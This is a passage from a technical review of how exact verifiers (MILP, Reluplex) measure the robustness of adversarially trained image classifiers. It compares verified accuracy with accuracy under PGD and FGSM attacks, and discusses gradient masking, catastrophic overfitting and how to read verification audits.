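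Surprisingly, the trained network was much easier to check, even though its searches had to cover larger distances. The L1 distance gave the same pattern, with 64 finished searches on the trained network and only 6 on the undefended one, too few for a comparison. Carlini and colleagues suspected that the trained network might use its ReLUs less. They counted the ReLUs that switch between active and inactive on the way from each image to its adversarial example, but found no significant difference between the networks, so the cause remained unknown.

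### Larger exact measurements

*Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) measured exact distances on a far larger scale. Marro and Lombardi took three small architectures for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, with between 1,922 and 79,510 parameters, and trained each in three ways: normally, with PGD adversarial training, and with a variant that also prunes the network and keeps more of its ReLUs stable. The PGD training allowed changes of 0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The resulting 18 networks were weak classifiers by current standards. On CIFAR-10, the normally trained ones reached only 48% to 56% accuracy.

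Marro and Lombardi attacked 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images with seven methods, including PGD, CW and random noise, and kept the closest adversarial example found for each image. They gave this distance as a starting limit to MIPVerify, the MILP verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, which searched for the exact minimum over all wrong classes for up to two hours per image. The whole project took about 45,000 core-hours. They measured the distance to the nearest point where the network's prediction changes, so their sample includes images that the network already misclassifies.

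Marro and Lombardi report how far the attacks overshot the exact distance, which shows how far a before-and-after comparison based on attacks can be trusted. They don't report the average exact distances before and after training, so their results don't provide a second factor to compare with 4.2. The table gives the overshoot of the seven attacks combined and the share of images for which MIPVerify found the exact minimum.

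| Architecture | Overshoot, normal training | Overshoot, PGD training | Solved exactly, normal training | Solved exactly, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.51% | 2.48% | 95.40% | 99.60% |
| MNIST B | 3.38% | 4.34% | 74.61% | 85.68% |
| MNIST C | 4.52% | 8.76% | 86.21% | 97.28% |
| CIFAR-10 A | 1.62% | 4.42% | 81.18% | 82.50% |
| CIFAR-10 B | 1.44% | 3.17% | 56.32% | 58.88% |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2.11% | 3.10% | 100% | 100% |

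The attacks overshot more on the PGD-trained network in all six pairs, whereas Carlini and colleagues had found almost equal gaps. Attacks therefore slightly overstate how much adversarial training increases the distance. On MNIST C, the distances found by attacks are 1.0876 times the exact distance after PGD training and 1.0452 times before, so the attacks overstate the increase by about 4% (1.0876/1.0452 ≈ 1.04). For the other five architectures, the overstatement is between 1% and 3%. Errors of this size could not produce an increase anywhere near the fourfold one of 2017.

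The attacks' errors grew more in absolute terms than in percentage terms. On MNIST C, the attacks came within one grey level (1/255) of the exact distance for 97% of the images on the normally trained network, but for only 49% on the PGD-trained one. The absolute errors grew because the percentage errors rose and the distances themselves were larger.

The errors are this small because the attacks are combined. On MNIST, PGD alone overestimated the distance to the nearest adversarial example by 11% on average, CW alone by 17.5% and FGSM by 44%. Running an attack for longer doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the Brendel and Bethge attack, which follows the decision boundary in search of a closer point, overestimated the distance by 51% with fast settings and by 509% with the settings Marro and Lombardi had chosen for strength. This hardly affected the combination, because other attacks found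 closer examples on the same images.

The table covers only images for which MIPVerify found the exact minimum. Marro and Lombardi excluded the rest, on average 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, and over 40% on CIFAR-10 B with either kind of training. The attacks may well do worse on these images, so the overshoot on a complete sample could be larger. Marro and Lombardi also warn that their results may not hold for other data or other defenses. All 12 defended networks used some form of PGD training, which leaves gradients that attacks can follow. A defense that masks gradients could produce a much larger gap.

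PGD-trained networks were easier to verify than undefended ones with MIPVerify, as they were with Reluplex. After PGD training, MIPVerify solved a larger share of the images on five of the six architectures, and all images on the sixth. This is consistent with the finding that adversarial training makes networks hard to verify, because that finding compares adversarial training with certified training. The variant that keeps ReLUs stable raised the solved share on CIFAR-10 B further, to 82%, but reduced accuracy from 56% to 37%.

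### Correcting attack distances with exact ones

Because the attacks overshoot by a fairly regular amount, an evaluator may be able to correct for it. For each network, Marro and Lombardi fitted a straight line that predicts the exact distance from the attack distance, and these lines explained over 99% of the variation on average. They then fitted more cautious lines, meant to lie above the exact distance for only 1% of images, and tested them on images not used for fitting. The lines were too high for 0.9% to 1.3% of these images in 35 of the 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and for 4.1% in the remaining one.

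This gives a statistical estimate, which is weaker than a proof for an individual image. It requires exact distances on the same network for a sample of images, and it is unreliable for images the verifier could not solve. For a small network with many test images, it could still save a great deal of computation, since the verifier would only have to handle the sample.

Marro and Lombardi had a practical reason to want such corrections. They propose a defense called Counter-Attack, which attacks each incoming image and flags it if the attack succeeds within ε. With an exact solver, the defense flags every image whose prediction was altered by a change of size up to ε, but with ordinary attacks it would miss some of them.

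In the worst case, training for robustness also appears to be harder than attacking. An attacker has to find only one change to an image that fools the network, whereas training has to find weights for which no allowed change does. Marro and Lombardi prove that finding such weights is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even when the network has to be robust on only one image. Most theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are strictly harder than those in NP, which include attacking a ReLU network. The proof uses specially constructed networks, so it doesn't show how hard training is for ordinary images.

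### Evidence from whole distributions

In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) examined robustness before and after adversarial training. For each input, they looked for the critical ε, the size of change at which the network stops being robust, and compared the distributions of these values across inputs. Their networks included some for CIFAR-10 and for GTSRB, a set of photographs of German traffic signs. Adversarial training significantly improved the distributions in most cases, on both training and test data.

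This is the broadest support for the 2017 result, though adversarial training did not help every network significantly. Bosman and colleagues found that complete verification took a lot of computation for some CIFAR-10 and GTSRB networks, which made the distributions for those networks less precise.

An average like 0.165 doesn't show how the distances are distributed. Bosman and colleagues found that most distributions of critical ε values from adversarially trained networks were not log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the values did not follow a bell curve. An evaluator therefore can't safely calculate the share of robust images at a given ε from the mean and spread of the distances, and has to look at the distribution itself. A rising mean can also hide cases like the seven pairs that got worse in 2017.

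### A comparison on three images

Xu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Conv-Reluplex*, reported that adversarial training repaired weaknesses that Reluplex had found in a convolutional MNIST network. Their evidence is much weaker than that of the other exact comparisons. Reluplex could not handle the convolutional and pooling layers, so they used it to check only the fully connected part of the network. They allowed each feature entering that part to change by up to 0.6, rather than allowing changes to the pixels.

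When Reluplex found a set of features that the network misclassified, a separate procedure tried to construct an image that would produce them, working backwards through the pooling and convolutional layers by solving linear constraints. If the constraints contradicted each other, Xu and colleagues discarded the result as spurious.

Xu and colleagues generated 200 adversarial examples for each of the digits 1, 3 and 6 and retrained the network on half of them, mixed with ordinary images. Accuracy on the other half rose from 0% to 99.65%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 94.98% to 94.89%. The improvement on adversarial examples is weak evidence about the distance to the nearest one, because these examples were made to fool the original network and the retrained network may have new ones elsewhere.

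The before-and-after check with Reluplex used one image of each digit:

- For the 1, the original network could be led to five wrong digits, and the retrained network to two.
- For the 3, the original network could be led to a 5 or an 8, and the retrained network to no wrong digit.
- The 6 gave the same result as the 3.

Reluplex's answers are exact for the fully connected part, but neither its counterexamples nor its proofs necessarily carry over to images. A counterexample may be impossible to produce, because some feature values within 0.6 of the original may not correspond to any image. A small change to the pixels may also move a feature by more than 0.6, so a proof over the features does not rule out a nearby adversarial image. Retraining adds another problem if it alters the convolutional layers, because a range of 0.6 in the features then covers different images before and after.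 The results for the three images are compatible with the larger exact studies but add almost nothing to them.

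## Can exact verification tell real robustness from gradient masking?

PGD adversarial training held up when verifiers measured exact distances, but it is slow because every PGD step needs its own gradient computation. Training with N steps takes roughly N times as long as ordinary training. Training on FGSM examples needs only one step per image, but researchers long dismissed it because a network can learn to defeat a one-step attack without becoming robust. FGSM training is a good test case for verifiers because some FGSM-trained networks score well due to gradient masking, while others may really be robust.

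### Why researchers distrusted FGSM training

FGSM takes a single step of size ε, so a network can do well in FGSM training by classifying the end point of that step correctly while misclassifying points along the way. For example, a network could have a single input x, which is 0 in the unaltered image and can vary between −1 and 1 (ε = 1), and a margin of |4x − 2| − 1. The margin is 1 at x = 0, falls to −1 at x = 0.5 and rises back to 1 at x = 1. The loss gradient at 0 correctly points towards larger x, but FGSM goes straight to x = 1, where the network is right. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches x = 0.5 after two steps and finds an adversarial example.

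Larger networks show a similar pattern. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that FGSM examples raise the loss much less than PGD examples do as FGSM training of a CIFAR-10 network goes on. The paper attributes this to a loss surface that curves sharply near the images, which makes FGSM's straight-line approximation unreliable. Under PGD training, the difference between the two losses stayed small. Gomes tested a network trained on FGSM examples with ε = 16/255. It classified 71% of unaltered images correctly and 88.5% after FGSM altered them by up to 16/255, so the attack made the images easier to classify, but PGD reduced accuracy to 0%.

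Attacks that rely less on a network's gradient sometimes work better when that gradient is masked. In *Defensive Quantization* (2019), an FGSM-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 94.18% accuracy when FGSM used the network's own gradients, but only 51.65% when the altered images came from a different network. (The paper's table also gives 51.65% for a second network under another attack, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.) *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a similar result by Tramèr and colleagues on larger image classifiers. Taking a small random step before the gradient step fooled adversarially trained networks more often than FGSM did, even though a random step should use the perturbation budget less effectively than a gradient step.

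### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, showed that FGSM training can work if the attack starts from a random point in the allowed set instead of the unaltered image. The attack then takes one gradient step and projects the result back into that set. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for ε = 8/255 and tested it with 50 steps of PGD and 10 random restarts.

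| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM, starting at the image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, 7 steps, similar fast schedule | 82.46% | 50.69% |

The first two networks are almost equally accurate on unaltered images, so ordinary test accuracy doesn't show that one of them has failed. A random start doesn't help when the step is 16/255, because a step that large pushes every pixel to the edge of its range wherever it started.

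Wong and colleagues call the failure catastrophic overfitting. Within a couple of passes over the training data, accuracy under PGD drops to 0%, while accuracy under FGSM stays high. They detected the drop by running a 5-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images after each pass. Stopping training at that point left the network in the first row with 38.86% accuracy under PGD, but only 71.14% on unaltered images.

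They suspected that too little variety in the training examples caused the overfitting. FGSM started from the unaltered image changes each pixel by ε, −ε or nothing, so training never includes changes of intermediate size, and the network may learn to resist only the extremes. The network with the margin |4x − 2| − 1 fails this way, since its adversarial examples lie between 0.25 and 0.75. Consistent with this, PGD's changes to images tended to lie further inside the allowed range for an overfitted network than for a robust one.

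Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this explanation and rejected it. They trained a network on PGD examples but first moved every pixel change to the edge of the range, so the network saw no intermediate changes. Its PGD accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% with ordinary PGD training. They argue that the random start helps because it makes the average change shorter. FGSM treats the loss as a straight line, which is more accurate over shorter distances. A random start with a step of 10/255 gives changes about as long as plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. With early stopping, training with that shorter step and no randomness gave a PGD accuracy of 45.35%, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM with the full step.

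To follow the collapse, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within ε of it. If the gradient is the same everywhere in the allowed set, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the worst change exactly. During plain FGSM training with ε = 8/255, the network collapsed around the 23rd pass over the data:

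- PGD accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.
- FGSM accuracy jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.
- Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

An evaluator who used only FGSM would have seen the network's robustness double at the moment it disappeared.

The collapse doesn't require a deep network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

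The random start only moves the collapse to a larger ε. With it, FGSM training worked up to ε = 9/255 instead of 6/255, but at 10/255 PGD accuracy was 0% again. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented the collapse even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than FGSM training. Other remedies support the view that randomness is not essential. *Bag of Tricks for FGSM Adversarial Training* (2022) stabilises training by hiding some of each image's pixels, and a fixed pattern per image is enough. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that before the collapse, the attack lowers the loss on a few training examples instead of raising it. Penalising these examples prevented the collapse.

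### The exact check on MNIST

PGD found an adversarial example for every test image that the failed networks classified correctly, so their exact robust accuracy is 0% and verification could not change that result. For the networks that withstood PGD, the attack gives only an upper bound on exact robust accuracy. PGD follows gradients, as FGSM does, so a network whose gradients misled both attacks would have produced the same scores.

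Wong and colleagues expected readers to be sceptical of networks trained with an attack much weaker than PGD, so they used exact verification. They trained two small MNIST networks with ε = 0.3, one on PGD examples and one on random-start FGSM examples. Each has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and a fully connected layer of 100 units. They took this architecture and the MILP verification method from Tjeng and colleagues.

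| Training method | Unaltered images | PGD, ε = 0.1 | Verified, ε = 0.1 | PGD, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.20% | 97.66% | 96.7% | 89.90% |
| FGSM, random start | 99.20% | 97.53% | 96.8% | 88.77% |

For the FGSM-trained network, PGD accuracy at ε = 0.1 was 97.53%, which is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Exact verification proved a lower bound of 96.8%. If both figures cover the same test images, attack misses and verifier timeouts together make up at most 0.73% of them. The corresponding figure for the PGD-trained network is 0.96%, so PGD was no worse at finding adversarial examples on the network trained only against one-step attacks. If gradient masking had merely hidden nearby adversarial examples from PGD, the gap would have been much larger.

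The paper doesn't report how many images the solver checked, what time limit it had or how many images timed out. If any timed out, 96.8% is a lower bound on the exact robust accuracy. The difference of 0.1 percentage points between the two networks means little, since it amounts to one image if the solver checked 1,000.

A more serious limit is that the solver checked robustness only up to ε = 0.1, a third of the ε used in training. At ε = 0.3, the MILP was too large to solve in a reasonable time, so the 88.77% is still only the accuracy under attack. A proof for a small ε doesn't rule out masking at a larger one. For example, a verifier would prove that the steep one-ReLU network on which PGD fails is robust to changes of up to 0.5, but that network has adversarial examples from 0.75 onwards. The MNIST networks might likewise be robust up to 0.1 and have adversarial examples between 0.1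 and 0.3 that the attack missed.

We also can't judge how reliable the training method is from two networks. In a separate MNIST experiment, Wong and colleagues repeated training with ten random seeds and tested the networks with PGD at ε = 0.3. Networks trained with their version of FGSM training averaged 86.21% accuracy under attack, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points. An older version by Tramèr and colleagues, with shorter steps and a more restricted random start, averaged 34.58% with a standard deviation of 36.06 points, so some of its networks were far more robust than others. A proof about one of these networks would not apply to another trained the same way.

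The CIFAR-10 networks were too large for the solver. Gomes later ran AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network published by Wong and colleagues, and accuracy fell from 49.5% under PGD to 42.5%. The drop is moderate, but 42.5% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and the figures suggest a sample of only about 200 images. Andriushchenko and Flammarion list the MNIST check among the reasons researchers believe PGD-trained networks are robust, along with the failure of public challenges to break larger ones. For larger networks, this belief relies on extrapolating from small ones.

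### How to read the result of an audit

Suppose an evaluator checks three defended networks on 1,000 test images each, and the attacks leave 900 images unbroken on every one. All three then have an attack accuracy of 90%. The verifier might return the following (invented) results:

| Network | Attack misses | Proofs | Timeouts | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 620 | 260 | 20 | 26.0% to 28.0% |
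| B | 8 | 880 | 12 | 88.0% to 89.2% |
| C | 15 | 185 | 700 | 18.5% to 88.5% |

On network A, the search for adversarial examples failed on most images. Gradient masking is the most obvious explanation, but an attack with too few steps, a badly chosen step size or no restarts could also miss this many. The evaluator can tell these causes apart by attacking the 620 images again with more steps and restarts. If the stronger attack succeeds on most of them, the first attack was too weak. If gradient attacks still fail from ordinary starting points but succeed from points close to the verifier's counterexamples, the gradients elsewhere were misleading the attack.

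Network B is robust on at least 88% of the images, and no future attack within the same threat model can change that. This doesn't prove that its gradients are useful. For example, the shallow one-ReLU network is robust even though its gradient at the unaltered input is zero.

The evaluator can conclude almost nothing from the result for network C, although it shows only 15 misses. The 200 settled images can't be treated as a fair sample of the other 700, which may be systematically harder because images close to the decision boundary tend to take longer to verify. Checking a smaller ε, as Wong and colleagues did, makes the problem easier to solve but tests a weaker robustness claim.

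The number of misses also depends on which attacks ran first. If FGSM had been the only attack on Andriushchenko and Flammarion's collapsed network, the network's attack accuracy would have been 86.7%, and all of those images would have been attack misses. Adding PGD would have left no misses. Evaluators should therefore report the attacks and their settings with the number of misses.

### Signs and metrics of masking

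Verification is often too slow, so evaluators usually look for indirect signs of masking. Gomes compared several of them on CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows the accuracy left after each attack. SPSA is a black-box attack, and the unlimited PGD attack can change pixels by any amount. The last column gives the cosine similarity between the changes found by FGSM and by PGD, which Gomes proposes as a metric for masking. A low value means that FGSM's single gradient step points in a different direction from the change PGD finds over many steps.

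| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Unlimited PGD | AutoAttack | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM training, collapsed | 73.0% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.07 |
| FGSM training, not collapsed | 33.5% | 27.5% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 26.0% | 0.70 |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.12 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0.0% | 39.0% | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% | 0.45 |

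Gomes classifies every network here except the second as gradient-masked. Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation are published defenses, and gradient clipping limits the size of weight updates during otherwise ordinary training.

The usual signs of gradient masking miss much of it. PGD with no limit on perturbation size should reduce any network's accuracy to 0%, so failing to do so is a sign of masking, but this happens on only one of the four masked networks. The black-box attack clearly beats FGSM on the collapsed network, but it doesn't beat PGD there, and it is much weaker than PGD on the gradient-clipped network. On Feature Scatter, PGD and SPSA agree to within half a point, but AutoAttack lowers the accuracy by another 28 points to 39%, which is still only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

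The cosine metric separates the two FGSM-trained networks well, but an undefended ResNet-18 also scores 0.06, so a low value can't distinguish a masked defense from no defense. The values also depend on the architecture, so an evaluator first needs a robust network of the same kind for comparison. Gomes acknowledges that a network whose loss is far from linear is not necessarily vulnerable. Gomes also judged the metrics without exact results, by how well they track the difference between FGSM accuracy and accuracy under stronger attacks. That difference could miss gradient masking that defeats all the attacks.

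A metric computed only from gradients at the unaltered input cannot replace a proof. The steep and the shallow one-ReLU networks have identical gradients there, but only the steep one has adversarial examples. The signs of gradient masking still help decide which networks to verify, and for networks too large to verify, they may be the only evidence besides stronger attacks.

### "Exact verification" without a verifier

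Some papers describe the results of attacks as verification results. Wang, Xu and Wang (2020), in *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training*, proposed DIP-FAT, a variant of random-start FGSM training. Before the FGSM step, it moves the image so that the network's scores shift in a random direction, which is meant to make the training examples more varied. They repeated the MNIST experiment of Wong and colleagues under the heading "Verified performance on MNIST" and referred to a table of "exact verification results". The table reports accuracy on unaltered images, under PGD at ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, and under FGSM at ε = 0.1, but includes no results from a verifier.

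A reader could tell this from the figures even without the column headings, because verified accuracy can never exceed attack accuracy on the same images. In the table of Wong and colleagues, the verified figures of 96.7% and 96.8% are below the PGD figures of 97.66% and 97.53%. In the table of Wang and colleagues, the last column has 97.7%, 97.1% and 97.6% for the three training methods, while PGD at the same ε gives 97.55%, 96.76% and 97.09%. All three are too high to be verified accuracies, and they are what we would expect from FGSM, the weaker attack.

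The next section, on "verified performance" on CIFAR-10, again reports only PGD accuracies as robustness figures. The best DIP-FAT network reached 45.93%, compared with 45.25% for random-start FGSM training. DIP-FAT may well work, but the paper supports it with the kind of evidence that exact verification was supposed to replace. Readers can check what a paper means by "verified" by looking for the name of the verifier, the time limit and the number of timeouts.

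### Checks since 2020

The MNIST result of 2020 still appears to be the main check of fast adversarial training with a complete verifier. More recent work has produced stronger attacks, better remedies for the collapse and some proofs that take little compute. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand and colleagues, 2024) studies N-FGSM, which adds stronger noise than random-start FGSM and leaves out the projection. N-FGSM is more stable but still collapses at larger ε. The paper reports that adding a certified-training loss based on interval bound propagation can prevent the collapse, even for plain FGSM at ε = 24/255, where training without the added loss had lost all PGD robustness by the third pass over the data.

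This approach also produces proofs. When De Palma and colleagues tuned one such loss on top of N-FGSM to make the network as easy to verify as possible, interval bounds alone proved almost 20% of CIFAR-10 validation images robust at ε = 8/255, a figure that masking can't inflate. However, the network lost a lot of accuracy under attack, and its training was no longer purely empirical. Because interval bounds are loose, a complete verifier might have proved considerably more images robust.

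The same study suggests why a complete verifier would struggle with ordinary FGSM-trained networks at large ε. As ε grew, the certified loss from interval bounds fell for PGD-trained networks but rose for N-FGSM-trained ones. Looser bounds usually leave more ReLUs unstable, so the verifier may time out most often on the networks whose robustness is most in doubt.

Certified-training papers already report the two figures an audit needs. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, for example, reports both AutoAttack accuracy and the accuracy proved by α,β-CROWN, and the exact robust accuracy lies between them. Papers on empirical defenses mostly report only accuracy under attack. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that scale badly and give loose bounds.

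## How far did exact results fall below reported robust accuracy?

Papers on empirical defenses rarely report verified accuracy, so most of the evidence on the gap comes from papers about verifiers and certified training. Tjeng and colleagues ran both PGD and their MILP verifier on the full 10,000-image test sets of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image. Nine of their eleven checks were on networks from certified training, and only two were on an empirical defense, PGD adversarial training.

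### Two adversarially trained networks

Both networks classify MNIST digits, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.1. One is fully connected, with two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each. The other is the small convolutional architecture that Wong and colleagues later used to check FGSM training. The table converts the published error rates into numbers of images.

| Outcome, out of 10,000 images | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
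|---|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 402 | 96 |
| Broken by PGD | 501 | 314 |
| Attack misses | 71 | 11 |
| Timeouts | 0 | 300 |
| Proved robust | 9,026 | 9,279 |
| Attack accuracy | 90.97% | 95.90% |
| Exact robust accuracy | 90.26% | 92.79% to 95.79% |

On the fully connected network, the error rate was 9.03% under PGD and 9.74% according to the verifier, which gave a definite answer for every image. The 90.97% accuracy measured with PGD was therefore 0.71 percentage points too high. PGD missed 71 of the 572 correctly classified images that have an adversarial example, or about one in eight. This correction is tiny compared with those for some of the ICLR 2018 defenses. PixelDefend's accuracy, for example, fell from 46% to 9% under a better attack.

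The convolutional network had an error rate of 4.10% under PGD, and the exact value lies between 4.21% and 7.21%. Its verified accuracy of 92.79% is 3.11 points below its accuracy of 95.90% under PGD. Confirmed attack misses account for 0.11 points of that gap, and the other 3 points are 300 images on which the verifier timed out. PGD missed between 11 of 325 breakable images (3%), if all 300 are robust, and 311 of 625 (50%), if none of them is.

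An adversarial example that the attack missed refutes the robustness claim for that image, but a timeout leaves the image's robustness undecided. Earlier work on the fully connected network shows that a low verified accuracy can therefore be misleading. Before the exact check, the best available proof method had certified only 84.59% of the images, 6.38 points below the accuracy under attack. The exact check showed that 5.67 of those points were robust images that the older method couldn't certify, and only 0.71 were images with adversarial examples that the attack had missed.

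These two networks may not be typical of adversarial training. Tjeng and colleagues trained both with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and found in a separate experiment that setting small weights to zero makes a network much faster to verify. They also trained the fully connected network against changes of up to 0.15 but tested it only up to 0.1. They don't state how many steps or restarts PGD used for these figures, so a more thorough PGD run might have found some of the 71 missed examples.

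### When most images time out

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, also checked adversarially trained networks, but gave the MILP verifier only 120 seconds per image. They counted an image as verified if either this verifier or a faster, incomplete one proved it robust. Their upper bound on exact robust accuracy counts only the images that PGD, the MILP verifier and one further attack all failed to break. The table covers their adversarially trained networks under L-infinity changes. Fashion-MNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing.

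| Data and network | ε | Verified accuracy | Upper bound on exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.1 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 0.1 | 4.5% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.1 | 27.0% | 78.5% |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 4/255 | 51.5% | 65.5% |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 4/255 | 19.0% | 70.5% |
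| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 2/255 | 11.5% | 47.5% |

Tjeng and colleagues proved 92.79% of images robust on a convolutional MNIST network, while Croce and colleagues proved none on a network with the same architecture and the same limit on the attacker. The two networks have different weights and were trained differently, and the time limits differ by a factor of ten. The second network resists attacks on 97% of images, so its verified accuracy of 0% reflects the limits of the verifiers and reveals very little about the defense.

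The upper bounds don't show how many adversarial examples PGD missed, because Croce and colleagues combined PGD with the other two sources of counterexamples.

Even wide ranges can settle some comparisons. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with a certified method that bounds the loss with linear programs had a verified accuracy of 52.0%, while the adversarially trained network could reach at most 47.5%. Among the fully connected traffic-sign networks, the certified network had a verified accuracy of 67.0%, compared with at most 65.5% for the adversarially trained one. In the other five cases the ranges overlap, so either network might be more robust.

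Even these two results need some caution. Croce and colleagues state that they checked the first 1,000 test images, which would give percentages in steps of 0.1, but all the figures in the table are multiples of 0.5. This suggests that they used only 200 images for the adversarially trained networks, in which case a lead of 1.5 points could easily be due to the choice of images.

The same difficulty affects their L2 results, which bound the average distance to the nearest adversarial example. On the fully connected MNIST network, adversarial training raised the distance found by CW from 0.98 to 1.23 but lowered the proven lower bound from 0.34 to 0.25, so the true average could have risen or fallen.

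Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, compared adversarial training with certified training based on interval bounds. They attacked each network using 200 PGD steps with 10 random restarts, then ran the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues for up to 10 minutes per image. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, accuracy under attack was 98.66% for the adversarially trained network and 97.89% for the certified one. The verifier proved a robust accuracy of at least 97.77% for the certified network but gave no useful bound for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network may well be more robust, but only the certified network's robust accuracy is known to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

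Gowal and colleagues counted an image as a failure if the MILP timed out and a fallback linear program also gave no answer. This is safe for guaranteeing accuracy, but it doesn't separate misses from timeouts. They report timeout counts only as an example, for small MNIST networks trained with another certified-training method. Out of 10,000 images, 3 timed out at ε = 0.1, 18 at 0.2 and 58 at 0.3.

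Some images on which a verifier times out are robust. On one MNIST network from a third kind of certified training, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues timed out on 1,645 images. A different verifier, made for that kind of network, proved 372 of them robust. Counting these proofs lowers the upper bound on the error rate from 30.81% to 27.09%.

### Larger gaps on networks from certified training

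Tjeng and colleagues found the largest gaps on certified networks, which are not empirical defenses. They checked four MNIST networks with the same convolutional architecture, each trained with linear-programming bounds for a different ε, and verification gave a definite result for every image on all four. The last column gives the percentage of images PGD missed, out of the correctly classified images that have an adversarial example.

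| ε | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Attack misses | Share missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.89% | 95.62% | 27 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 90.46% | 89.32% | 114 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 77.30% | 74.21% | 309 | 21% |
| 0.4 | 60.78% | 51.02% | 976 | 43% |

The gap between the PGD and exact error rates grew from 4.11% against 4.38% at ε = 0.1 to 39.22% against 48.98% at ε = 0.4. These gaps don't refute the robustness claims for these networks, which were based on proofs. At ε = 0.4, the earlier proof method guaranteed an accuracy of 37.51%, and exact verification raised that figure by 13.5 points. The gaps show how unreliable PGD can be, even on networks that weren't designed specifically to resist it.

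We can't tell from this table alone whether the gap grows because of ε or because the networks differ. However, Gowal and colleagues seem to have tested one network at three values of ε, since their rows for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 all have the same training ε of 0.4 and the same error rate of 1.66% on unaltered images. The gap between PGD accuracy and verified accuracy on this network grew from 0.58 points at ε = 0.2 to 1.93 at 0.3 and 4.54 at 0.4. Some of this growth may come from timeouts, which also tend to become more common as ε rises.

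The gap also depends on how many unaltered images the network classifies correctly. On CIFAR-10, Tjeng and colleagues found 161 attack misses and 36 timeouts on a small certified network at ε = 2/255, but 77 misses and 31 timeouts on a certified residual network with over 100,000 ReLUs at ε = 8/255. The larger network already misclassified 73% of the unaltered images, which left PGD with fewer images to miss. PGD missed a similar share of the breakable images, 15% on the small network and 18% on the larger one.

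An adversarially trained network might have gradients that are easier or harder for PGD to follow, so it would be wrong to subtract the ten-point gap at ε = 0.4 from its attack accuracy. Finding the network's own gap requires running the verifier on it, and the verifier often fails on such networks. At ε = 0.3, Wong and colleagues could not solve the MILP for their FGSM-trained network, and Gowal and colleagues could not verify their PGD-trained one.

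### Which adversarial examples does PGD miss?

Tjeng and colleagues also looked at which images PGD misses. They computed the minimal adversarial distortion for the MNIST test images on the four certified networks in the last table. They then grouped the breakable images by this distortion into bins 0.01 wide and ran PGD from one random starting point per image.

PGD almost always succeeded when the nearest adversarial example was close to the original image, but its success rate fell sharply on all four networks when that distance was just under ε. At the same distance, PGD did better on networks trained for a smaller ε, as long as the distance was well below that smaller ε.

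Whether PGD finds an adversarial example depends on the share of the allowed region from which its steps lead to one. This share is usually large when the nearest adversarial example is close to the original input, and may be small when it is near the region's edge.

In the steep one-ReLU network, the margin starts to fall at x = 0.5 and a random start succeeds 25% of the time. If the fall began at 0.05, the nearest adversarial example would be at 0.3 and 47.5% of starts would succeed. If it began at 0.7, the nearest one would be at 0.95 and 15% would succeed. If ten pixels all had to start beyond the point where the margin begins to fall, the chance would be about one in 1,700 for a fall that began at 0.05 and one in 170 million for one that began at 0.7.

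Gowal and colleagues examined in detail one adversarial example that PGD missed. They tested an image of an 8 from the MNIST test set on a network from certified training with ε = 0.1. The network still classified the image as an 8 after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, but the MILP verifier found an allowed change that made the network classify it as a 2.

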